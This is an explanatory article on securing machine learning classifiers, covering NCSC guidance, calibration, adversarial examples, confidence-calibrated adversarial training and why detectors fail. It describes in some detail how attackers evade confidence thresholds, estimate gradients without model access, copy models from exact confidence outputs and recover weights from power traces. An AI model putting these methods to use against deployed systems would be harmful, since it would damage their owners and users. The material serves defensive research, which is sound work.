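# Designing machine learning models to resist adversarial inputs and copying: calibrated confidence, abstention and smaller architectures

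## The design advice and the attacks it is meant to stop

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts to fit example data. An attacker can alter an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer, or copy the model without permission by using its answers or measurements of the hardware it runs on. Most protection against these attacks is outside the model, in passwords, contracts and network security, but developers can also build some into the model's design. They can train the model to give low confidence on altered or unfamiliar inputs, allow it to decline to answer, or make it smaller and simpler so that there is less to attack or copy.

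The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on computer security, published *Principles for the security of machine learning* in August 2022. The document makes three recommendations about the model itself. Developers should keep the model's capacity in proportion to the training data and the task. If they need a complex model, they should consider using either maximum softmax probability or temperature scaling to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model was trained on. They should also consider pruning, which removes parts of a trained network that contribute little. NCSC offered these recommendations as guidance rather than a checklist, and cautioned that many defences from academic research are imperfect or untested outside it.

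### Capacity, and the case against too much of it

A model's capacity is how complicated a pattern it can express. It depends on the architecture (a decision tree, say, or a neural network) and the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line fitted to scattered points has two parameters and can express only a trend, while a network with millions of weights can pass through every point and take arbitrary values between them.

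That arbitrary behaviour is one of the two risks NCSC named in 2022. Training constrains a model's behaviour near the training examples, but a flexible model can do almost anything away from them. If the data covers the possible inputs sparsely, the unreliable region is large and an attacker can search it. The other risk is malware hidden in the weights. The low-order bits of a 32-bit weight barely affect the output, so someone who tampers with the model file can overwrite them with code. At one byte per weight, a network of 100 million weights could hold 100 megabytes of code.

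The revised edition of NCSC's guidance, *Machine learning principles*, covers a third risk, memorised training data. DataGuidance's *UK* (2024), a legal news notice, reports that NCSC announced the edition on 22 May 2024. A network with more weights than it needs can fit individual training records almost exactly. An attacker who queries it may then work out whether a person's record was in the training set (membership inference) or reconstruct part of the record (model inversion).

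NCSC also warned in 2022 against models that are too simple for their task. They generalise badly, and their weaknesses, especially around unusual cases, make them easier to trick. NCSC therefore advised developers to match capacity to the data, not to make every model as small as possible. In the 2024 text, it mentions only poor performance as a consequence of low capacity, but still lists underfitting (the technical name for this failure) among the security issues that developers should understand. In the same passage, it acknowledges that a model with too much capacity may perform and generalise well, so developers cannot rely on test accuracy to reveal excess capacity.

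The advice on pruning changed more. In 2022 NCSC described pruning techniques as promising in the laboratory but "relatively untested in deployment", and often harmful to performance. It recommended them only where more pragmatic techniques had fallen short, and advised measuring accuracy, robustness and size before and after pruning, as well as computation time. The 2024 edition still cautions that researchers have explored pruning mostly in academic settings, but it drops the condition on when to use it and the list of measurements. The list was worth keeping, because a developer who compares only accuracy before and after pruning learns nothing about how pruning affected the model's resistance to attacks.

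NCSC kept its advice on out-of-distribution detection largely unchanged in 2024. It moved the advice to a principle on cleaning up inputs, but still lists maximum softmax probability and temperature scaling as options and still suggests that such detection could catch adversarial attacks in some cases. Much of the new material concerns large language models and supply chains.

NCSC states each risk of excess capacity in a line or so, with no experiment and no figure for how much capacity is too much. Its rules of thumb for dataset size, such as 1,000 images per class in computer vision, concern how much data a model needs to work well and were not derived from attacks. Agencies from 18 countries have since backed the advice by signing *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, by NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which the Australian Cyber Security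 Centre (2023) posted on 27 November 2023. The guidelines state that architecture and parameter count affect, among other factors, how robust a model is to changes in its inputs, and that simpler, more transparent models may have benefits. They refer readers to NCSC's principle on capacity for details. In a separate paper on attacks against machine learning, NCSC judged that the dedicated defences are often not yet mature or widely deployed, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

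Developers often combine pruning with quantisation, which stores weights or intermediate results with fewer bits. For example, if a developer stores each weight as a whole number of steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 24, and the network computes with 0.24. Using 8 bits per weight instead of 32 makes the file four times smaller but introduces a small rounding error in every weight. Pruning can remove single weights, typically those closest to zero, or whole neurons. Only removing larger blocks reliably speeds up the network on ordinary hardware, because the hardware still includes scattered zeros in its calculations.

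### Confidence, calibration and temperature

Both of the detection methods that NCSC names work on the last step of a classifier. A neural network that sorts images into classes ends by computing one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

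Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The largest resulting probability is the model's confidence in its answer. For example, suppose three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0.

| Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.164 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

Doubling the temperature lowers the confidence from 0.94 to 0.74. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change which one is largest. Temperature scaling therefore changes the model's confidence without affecting its accuracy.

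Developers usually make this adjustment to calibrate a model, which means making its stated confidence match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with confidence 0.9, about 90% of them are correct. Trained networks are often overconfident, and a developer can correct for this by trying different temperatures on labelled examples held back from training and keeping the one whose probabilities best fit the labels. The common measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 85% of them right, and gives 40 more with an average confidence of 0.70 and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10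 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's confidence will be calibrated under attack, because the error is averaged over inputs like the held-back examples, and an attacker does not draw inputs from those examples. A model can also have a calibration error of zero and be useless, for example if it assigns 0.1 to every class in a balanced ten-class problem.

Maximum softmax probability, or MaxProb, treats an input as suspect when the model's confidence falls below a threshold set by the developer. This relies on unfamiliar inputs producing flat probabilities, but they may still produce high confidence. If the logits are simple weighted sums of the input values, then doubling every value doubles the logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0. The confidence rises to 0.997, even though the input is now further from anything in the training data. Softmax has no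 option for "none of these" because the probabilities over the known classes must add up to one for any input.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence, so such an alarm may flag a different set of inputs. For example, an input with logits 2.6, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.931 at temperature 1, just below the 0.936 of the example above, but 0.78 at temperature 2, well above that example's 0.74. If the ranking stayed the same, a developer could get the same effect by moving the threshold. Experiments are needed to show whether a different temperature flags the right inputs.

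There is also some tension within the guidance. In both editions, NCSC tells designers to plan for a spike in the model's error rate and says they cannot rely on the model to identify it, yet MaxProb relies on the model's own output.

### Altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. NCSC calls the use of such inputs an evasion attack. The perturbation size, usually written as epsilon, is the largest change the attack may make. For images, the most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an epsilon of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Another measure is the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. The two measures use different scales, so a figure for epsilon means little unless the measure is also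 given.

Tiny changes to an image can fool a model because their effects add up across many pixel values. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's logits are weighted sums of those values and are again 4, 1 and 0, so the gap between the top two classes is 3. Suppose also that the weights for those two classes differ by 0.05 on average, ignoring sign. An attacker who moves every value by epsilon, each in the direction that narrows the gap, shrinks it by 3,072 × 0.05 × epsilon. A change of about 0.02 per value, or 5 brightness steps out of 255, is therefore enough to make the wrong class win.

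Real networks are not plain weighted sums, so attackers work in small steps. They compute the gradient, which shows how to change each input value to increase the model's error. They take a small step in that direction, trim any change that exceeds epsilon, and repeat. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the epsilon limit. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better search might find changes that make the model misclassify more inputs.

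Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model's architecture and weights. NCSC called this the transparent-box case in 2022 and the open-box case in 2024; NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the older term white-box. In the opaque-box, closed-box or black-box case, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. This makes an attack slower but still possible. The attacker can change an input slightly, measure how the model's confidence changes, and estimate the gradient from the differences. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting inputs on the target. NCSC warns that this transfer works especially well when both models are derived from the same public model.

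### Copying a model

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering its weights, from its answers or from measurements of it running. Exact confidence values help an attacker do this. The simplest example is logistic regression, a basic two-class model that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. Because the conversion is reversible, each exact probability gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 10 features has 11 unknowns, so 11 well-chosen queries recover it completely. Neural networks take far more queries, and attackers often train a substitute on the collected answers instead. NCSC therefore suggests asking whether users need confidence "to multiple decimal places" or could manage with the classification alone. Withholding the detail makes both extraction and evasion harder,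 though NCSC acknowledges that some attacks need only the final answer.

A side channel is information that a computation gives off as it runs, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the electromagnetic signal it emits. An attacker can use it to recover a model's weights without using the model's answers. A trace is a recording of one such signal during one run of the model. The power a chip draws depends partly on the values it is handling, so an attacker can use power traces to test guesses for a weight. The attacker feeds in known inputs, predicts how the power would vary across them if a guess were right, and compares the prediction with the traces. The guess that matches best is probably the true weight, and a weight stored in 8 bits has only 256 possible values to try.

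An attacker generally has to be near a device to measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, but can sometimes measure timing over a network. NCSC points out that when a product sold to the public contains a model, attackers can get physical access by buying the product and can then examine it freely, and an attack that works on one unit may work on every other.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

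Researchers consider a defence tested only after an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed by someone who knows about that defence. The reason is easiest to see with a confidence alarm.

In the earlier example of the small image with logits 4, 1 and 0, the developer could make the model reject every input whose confidence is below 0.9. Rejection, or abstention, means declining to give a prediction. An ordinary attack stops as soon as the wrong class has the highest logit. This takes 5 brightness steps, at which point the top two logits are almost level at 2.5 and the confidence is about 0.48, so the model rejects the image. If the developer tested a thousand images with only this attack, the defence would look close to perfect.

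An attacker who knows about the threshold uses the same technique but stops later. If the alteration lowers the first logit by as much as it raises the second and leaves the third unchanged, then at 10 steps the logits are about 1, 4 and 0. The model now gives the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.94, so the threshold does not flag the input. Researchers have broken published detectors of altered images in much the same way, by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attack optimises.

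In this example, the defence still stops an attacker limited to 8 steps. At that point the model predicts the wrong class with a confidence of 0.83, which is below the threshold, so it rejects the input. The same attack succeeds against the model that cannot reject. Testing with the ordinary attack would have greatly overstated this benefit, so measuring it requires the adaptive attack.

A defence can also block an attack method without removing the weakness it exploits. Some designs make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding inputs or adding randomness, so that an attack by small steps fails. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or using examples from a substitute model. The same reasoning applies to copying. If a model gives false answers to strange-looking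 queries, a fair test needs an attacker who knows this and sends ordinary-looking ones. If a device adds noise to its power signal, the test needs an attacker who records more traces and averages them.

It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the design, even though real attackers often know less, because designs leak and developers cannot easily change one once a model is in use. Even adaptive testing cannot establish that a model is robust, since a more inventive attacker may succeed where the tester failed. Mathematical proofs of robustness avoid this problem, but they cover only the kinds and sizes of change to the input that they assume.

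### The claims to test

These designs rest partly on the claim that low confidence exposes attacks. People believe this because, as in the example, confidence dips as an input crosses from one class to another. But this may fail because an attacker allowed a large enough perturbation can push the input further, until the model is confident in the wrong class. The claim could still hold if training ensured that no input within the allowed perturbation size received high confidence in a wrong class. That is a much stronger property than good calibration on ordinary data, and a developer has to train for it deliberately.

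Allowing a model to abstain also makes robustness easier to achieve, because the model can respond to an altered input by either answering correctly or declining. The drawback is that the model or filter may also turn away legitimate inputs, and the share it turns away is called the false rejection rate. A classifier that rejected everything would never be fooled, so a robustness figure for a model that can abstain is meaningless without its false rejection rate. At a rate of 5%, a service that handles a million legitimate requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. An attacker who wants to make the service useless to other people may even try to cause refusals.

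The claim that smaller models are harder to attack or copy covers several different threats. NCSC's argument about unreliable regions gives some reason to expect smaller models to resist altered inputs better, and anyone can check this by attacking a network before and after pruning it. The logistic regression example suggests the opposite for copying, because a model with fewer unknowns can be copied with fewer queries. Using fewer bits per weight likewise leaves a side-channel attacker fewer values to try. None of NCSC's three reasons against excess capacity concerns model theft. If a smaller design does make copying harder, the cause must be something more specific than size, such as weights that affect the signal less or calculations that the attacker cannot line up from one trace to the next.

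## Training a classifier to be unsure of altered images

Calibrating a classifier on ordinary images does not control its confidence on images that an attacker has altered. In confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes on the results, so that a confidence threshold can later reject such images. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced the method and reported that it protects even against kinds of attack left out of training. Stronger attacks have since undone a good part of that protection.

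### High confidence far from the training data

Most image classifiers of this kind are ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network becomes arbitrarily close to 100% confident as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

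The proof follows an input $x$ as a growing factor $\alpha$ multiplies all its values. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as the on-off pattern stays the same, the logits are plain weighted sums of the input values plus constants. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. These regions have no dents, so an input moving outwards in a straight line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. If class 1 has the steepest slope, the confidence in it is

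$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq 1} e^{-\alpha(s_1-s_k)+(a_k-a_1)}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network.

Temperature scaling, one of the two detection methods that NCSC suggests, does not help with these inputs. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature makes them change more slowly as the input moves, so the input has to move further to reach a given confidence. The confidence still approaches 1, so a confidence threshold would accept such an input.

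The theorem does not apply directly to images, because an attacker cannot scale pixel values beyond their maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which they scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the noise images.

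As a remedy, they also included noise images in training and pushed the network towards equal probabilities on them. The network's average confidence on new noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But when they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point of highest confidence, the average was still 0.985. It fell to 0.112 only when they ran such a search during training and trained on the images it found. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. It lowered confidence much less on adversarial examples made from real photographs, where the average was still 0.633, and a confidence threshold separated these from clean photographs hardly better than chance. CCAT applies the same kind of training to the neighbourhood of real images.

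### What the network learns to answer

CCAT modifies ordinary adversarial training, in which the developer changes training images to fool the network, keeping the changes within a chosen limit, and trains it to give the original labels with full confidence. Stutz and colleagues argue that this confidence is hard to extend sensibly beyond the images used in training, and that attackers can often fool the network with changes just over the limit.

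Ordinary adversarial training can also give a network contradictory targets. Suppose the data consist of two inputs with different labels, 70% of the data fall on the first, and the largest permitted perturbation turns either input into the other. The network is then trained to give both labels, with full confidence, to each input. It does best by always giving the more common label, which is wrong 30% of the time. CCAT instead sets equal probabilities as the target for the attacked copies, so only the clean copies favour a label, and the network can get both inputs right. Stutz and colleagues proved this for any split of the data between the two inputs.

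In each round of training, the developer takes a batch of images, leaves half of them clean with their usual labels, and attacks the other half. The attack looks for the change $\delta$, within the limit $\epsilon$, that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $f_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The usual attack instead lowers the probability of the correct class, which can produce an image that the network classifies with low confidence. Suppose that for one altered image the network gives the correct class 0.02 and each of nine others about 0.11, and for a second it gives the correct class 0.05 and one wrong class 0.90. The usual attack would select the first image, which any sensible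 confidence threshold would reject, while the attack in CCAT would select the second, which would be accepted.

The developer then replaces the label of the attacked image with a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, \text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

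The term $\text{onehot}(y)$ stands for a probability of 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, which makes the label fade quickly. With ten classes, the network learns these targets:

| Largest change, as a share of the limit | Weight $\lambda$ on the correct label | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
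| One tenth | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| One half | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| The whole limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

At one tenth of the limit, for example, $\lambda$ is $0.9^{10} = 0.349$, and the correct class receives $0.349 + 0.651/10 = 0.414$. At half the limit, the target is almost uniform. The hope is that the network will keep giving uniform answers beyond the limit, where it was not trained, because nothing there favours any particular class.

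After training, the developer sets the confidence threshold using only clean images. Stutz and colleagues held back 1,000 test images and chose a threshold at which the network would reject at most 1% of those it classified correctly. For one of their networks, which reads house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6. If that network reproduced its training targets exactly, a change about 6% as large as the limit would bring its confidence below the threshold.

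The 1% covers only clean images that the network classifies correctly, and the network may also reject many that it gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, the threshold reduced the error on clean images from 10.1% of all images to 6.7% of accepted ones. If the network rejected exactly 1% of its correct answers, it must also have rejected more than a third of its wrong ones, for a total of between 4% and 5% of all clean images.

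### Results on attacks inside and outside the training

Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They trained only against attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 (about 8 of 255 brightness steps) for the other two. They then attacked the networks in other ways too. One attack limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, another limited the sum of all the changes, and a third limited the number of pixels changed. A fourth could completely rewrite a border two or three pixels wide.

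For each of the first four measures of size, they used seven attacks with up to 50 random starting points and 5,000 steps, some with full access to the network and some with access only to its answers. They adapted most of these to seek high confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most successful attack result for each image. They also let the ordinary adversarially trained network reject images, with a threshold set by the same 1% rule. The error under attack in the table is the share of images for which an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted, among the test images that the attacker can get the network to accept.

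| Test (error in %) | SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no rejection | 3.4 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| Clean images, with rejection | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Per-pixel limit 0.03, as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Per-pixel limit 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Straight-line distance up to 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
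| Sum of changes up to 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Up to 10 pixels changed | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Rewritten border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The ordinary network in this table trained on half clean and half attacked images, as CCAT does. Training it only on attacked images made it somewhat more robust to the familiar attack (48.3% error on SVHN and 59.9% on CIFAR-10) but less accurate on clean images.

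These figures support the main claim on SVHN, where CCAT had far lower error on every unfamiliar attack. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was also large for most of them, but more than half of the accepted images could be misclassified when the attack limited the distance or the sum of changes. CCAT did worse than ordinary adversarial training on the attack both had trained against, and both failed when its limit was doubled. Two larger adversarially trained networks did much better on the familiar attack, with errors of 43.5% and 45.1%. One of them had roughly ten times as many weights as the CCAT network, so the comparison does not isolate the training method.

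On MNIST, CCAT had an error of 7.4% on the familiar attack, against 1.7% for ordinary adversarial training. When the limit rose from 0.3 to 0.4, ordinary adversarial training failed on every image, while CCAT's error rose only to 11.9%. On all three datasets, CCAT also rejected every image made by altering random noise to raise the network's confidence, whereas the ordinary adversarially trained networks accepted at least 75% of them.

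CCAT's clearest gain over ordinary adversarial training is in accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, an unprotected network had a clean error of 8.3%. CCAT raised that error by about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 for ordinary adversarial training.

The SVHN results should have raised doubts about the robustness figures. Against ordinary adversarial training, the best single attack run produced an error of 52.1%, close to the 56.0% from all 84 runs together. Against CCAT, the best single run reached only 23.6%, while all the runs together reached 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues took this as a sign that CCAT is harder to break, but it also means that different runs were finding different weaknesses and that more or better runs might find others. CCAT is designed to make the network's output almost constant near the edge of the permitted region, which leaves an attack that follows the gradient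 with little to guide it.

### A stronger search

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes another attack on CCAT. It targets each wrong class in turn, maximises the logarithm of the network's confidence in that class, and keeps the best result. Trying each class separately prevents the attack from settling early on whichever wrong class has the highest confidence at that point. The logarithm probably also helps, because it magnifies differences between very small probabilities, which are common where the network's answers are nearly uniform.

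An image counted as an error if the network misclassified or rejected the unaltered version, or if an attacker could alter it so that the network gave a wrong answer without rejecting it. A stricter count also included images that the network rejected after a change of up to 5% of the attacker's limit. Both networks in this table can reject images when their confidence is low.

| Dataset and per-pixel limit | Ordinary adversarial training, error in % | CCAT, error in % | Ordinary, stricter rule | CCAT, stricter rule |
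|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 8.5 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 88.2 | 94.5 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0 | 72.3 | 50.1 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

On SVHN, CCAT lost its advantage over ordinary adversarial training in newer tests by Chen and colleagues. In the original tests, CCAT had an error of 53.1% at a limit of 0.06, against 88.4% for ordinary adversarial training. At almost the same limit, the newer tests measured 94.5% against 88.2%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the newer measure treats rejected clean images as errors and has a different denominator. The newer threshold also rejected 5% of correctly classified clean images on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but that should have favoured CCAT, because Stutz and colleagues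 had found that rejecting more clean images improved their own results slightly. Within the newer tests, both networks faced the same kind of attack, and CCAT was no better than ordinary adversarial training on SVHN and clearly worse on CIFAR-10 at the smaller limit. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which is a reason for some caution, though they designed the attacks on every method by the same principles.

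The original claim still holds in part, because CCAT held up on MNIST at the larger limit, where ordinary adversarial training failed completely. The newer attacks all limited the change to each pixel value, so they did not test CCAT's results against attacks limited by straight-line distance, the sum of changes or the number of altered pixels. Those results were CCAT's largest gains on CIFAR-10, and given what happened on SVHN, they need to be retested with the stronger search.

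The stricter rule also reveals that an attacker who only wants refusals can get them from CCAT easily. On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, changes of at most 0.02, or 5% of the limit, were enough to make the network reject 99.3% of the test images. This happens because the network is trained to be unsure after almost any adversarial change, including changes so small that it could easily have given the right answer. On the colour images, where the limit is 8/255, 5% of the limit is less than one brightness step (1/255), so an ordinary image file could not store such a change. But a change of one full step, an eighth of the limit, already lowers the training target for the correct class to 0.34. In a system where a human must handle each refusal, as when a self-driving car cannot read a traffic sign, these refusals could matter as much as wrong answers.

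Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, give another reason why CCAT's confidence on altered images may not stay low. During training, the target controls the probability of the correct class. When the network is in use, nobody knows the correct class, so the threshold has to use the highest class probability. If the network misclassifies an image, that probability belongs to a wrong class and need not follow the pattern learned in training.

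They measured how much this difference matters in an ordinary adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 53.6% of attacked images correctly. With a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct answers, 57.2% of the accepted answers were correct. Applying the threshold to the probability of the correct class instead raised this to 88.8%. A deployed model cannot do this because it would need the correct answer in advance, but the experiment shows how much useful information ordinary confidence leaves out. For a network with no adversarial training, the confidence threshold did not help. Accuracy under attack was 0.22% without it and 0.18% with it.

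Among classifiers that must answer every input, Pang and colleagues reported that the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, struggled to exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with extra training data. Chen and colleagues gave the same figure in 2023. It dates from the period of these experiments and is not the current record. In the newer tests, CCAT achieved the equivalent of 27.7%, even though it could reject altered images, while a network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training achieved 50%.

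### Attacks that leave the answer alone

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wanted either a wrong answer or a refusal. An attacker can also leave every answer unchanged and alter only the confidence, so that right answers get low confidence and wrong ones get high confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, call their version of this attack ACE, for attack on confidence estimation.

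ACE computes how each pixel affects the model's confidence in its current answer. If the answer is right, ACE moves all the pixels one step in the direction that lowers the confidence. If the answer is wrong, it moves them in the direction that raises it. When the step would change the answer, ACE halves it and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt fails. The model's accuracy therefore stays the same, so monitoring for a rise in the error rate, which NCSC advises designers to plan for, would not detect the attack.

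Such an attack can also work with smaller changes to the image than a normal attack, which fails unless it changes the predicted class. ACE partly succeeds as soon as one wrong answer has higher confidence than one right answer.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of the networks, EfficientNetB0, classified 77.67% of them correctly both before and after the attack. But when the attack had full access to the network and could change each pixel value by up to 0.005, almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong. The error rate, averaged over every possible share of accepted answers from the most confident one to all of them, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. This was much worse than the rate of about 22% that shuffling the confidence values at random would have given.

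An attacker without access to the network can compute the changes on substitute networks. Galil and El-Yaniv used ten networks of a different design to raise EfficientNetB0's average to 18.5% at the same limit and to 30.1% at a limit of 0.05. At the smaller limit, the average change was just over one brightness step. In the attack with full access, it was about two thirds of a step, which an ordinary image file could not store exactly.

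More elaborate estimates of confidence were only a little harder to disrupt. An ensemble averages the answers of several networks. Larger ensembles resisted better than smaller ones, but the average error of an ensemble of five still rose from 6.4% to 29.1% at the limit of 0.05 when the substitutes had different designs. SelectiveNet, which trains a separate output to decide when to abstain, also failed. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised one version's error rate on the images it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%. The most damaging attack on SelectiveNet targeted the softmax confidence, even though the network did not use it to decide what to reject.

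ACE's one serious practical weakness is that the attacker must know the correct answer for each image to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. A second accurate model could supply a good guess. In some cases the attacker does not need the correct answer. Someone who wanted to ruin a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal, whether or not the applicants were likely to repay.

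All of these experiments used image classifiers, whose confidence is computed from the logits. When a language model writes that it is 90% sure, that figure is part of the generated text, so these results don't show how reliable it would be under attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that ordinary adversarial training gave no significant protection against ACE. They did not test CCAT, but its design suggests that it would resist only half of the attack. CCAT trains the network directly against high confidence in wrong answers, so raising that confidence should be harder than with an ordinary network, at least for attackers who search less thoroughly than Chen and colleagues did. Lowering confidence in right answers should be easy, because CCAT trains the network to lose confidence after small adversarial changes. The near-total rejection rates under the stricter rule show that attackers can exploit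 this.

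## Rejecting altered inputs instead of classifying them

A detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that building a robust detector is not much easier than building a robust classifier. With unlimited computing time, anyone who has a robust detector can turn it into a classifier that resists changes half as large. Many researchers have built detectors because it seemed easier to notice that someone had altered an image than to work out what the image showed before. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training with a threshold produces one kind of detector. Others apply a statistical test to the values inside the network, or use a second network to spot attacks.

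Practical tests had already cast doubt on detection. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that seven papers had proposed over the previous year, and broke all ten, both with full access to the model and without it. They chose what each attack optimised to suit the detector it targeted. They concluded that adversarial examples lack the intrinsic differences from natural images that the detectors' designers had assumed.

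Some of the broken detectors were neural networks. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) points out that a method that fools the classifier can fool such a detector in much the same way. The paper instead proposes a detector built from hand-designed image statistics, and argues that attackers cannot apply the same method to it directly. This is weak protection, because an attacker can get around it in the same ways they can get around rounding.

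Carlini and Wagner also advised later designers to use a strong attack, test on more than MNIST, and report how many clean inputs the detector wrongly flags as well as how many attacks it catches. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which summarises this advice, adds that a stronger attack in 2018 broke feature squeezing, a detector that compares a network's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it.

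### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects each altered version within $\epsilon$. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it also rejects the unaltered image. A classifier with no reject option must classify every altered version within $\epsilon$ correctly to be robust at that distance.

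The theorem concerns any detector that gets a share $\alpha$ of clean images wrong and fails to be robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a share $\beta$. From it, one can build a classifier that gets at most a share $\alpha$ of clean images wrong and fails to be robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at most a share $\beta$. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the received image $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's class.
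2. If the detector rejects it, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the class that the detector gives to that image. If there is none, guess.

To prove that this works, take an original image $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and suppose that an attacker has changed it into $\hat{x}$ by moving it at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its answer is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the detector gives no wrong answers there. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

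$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

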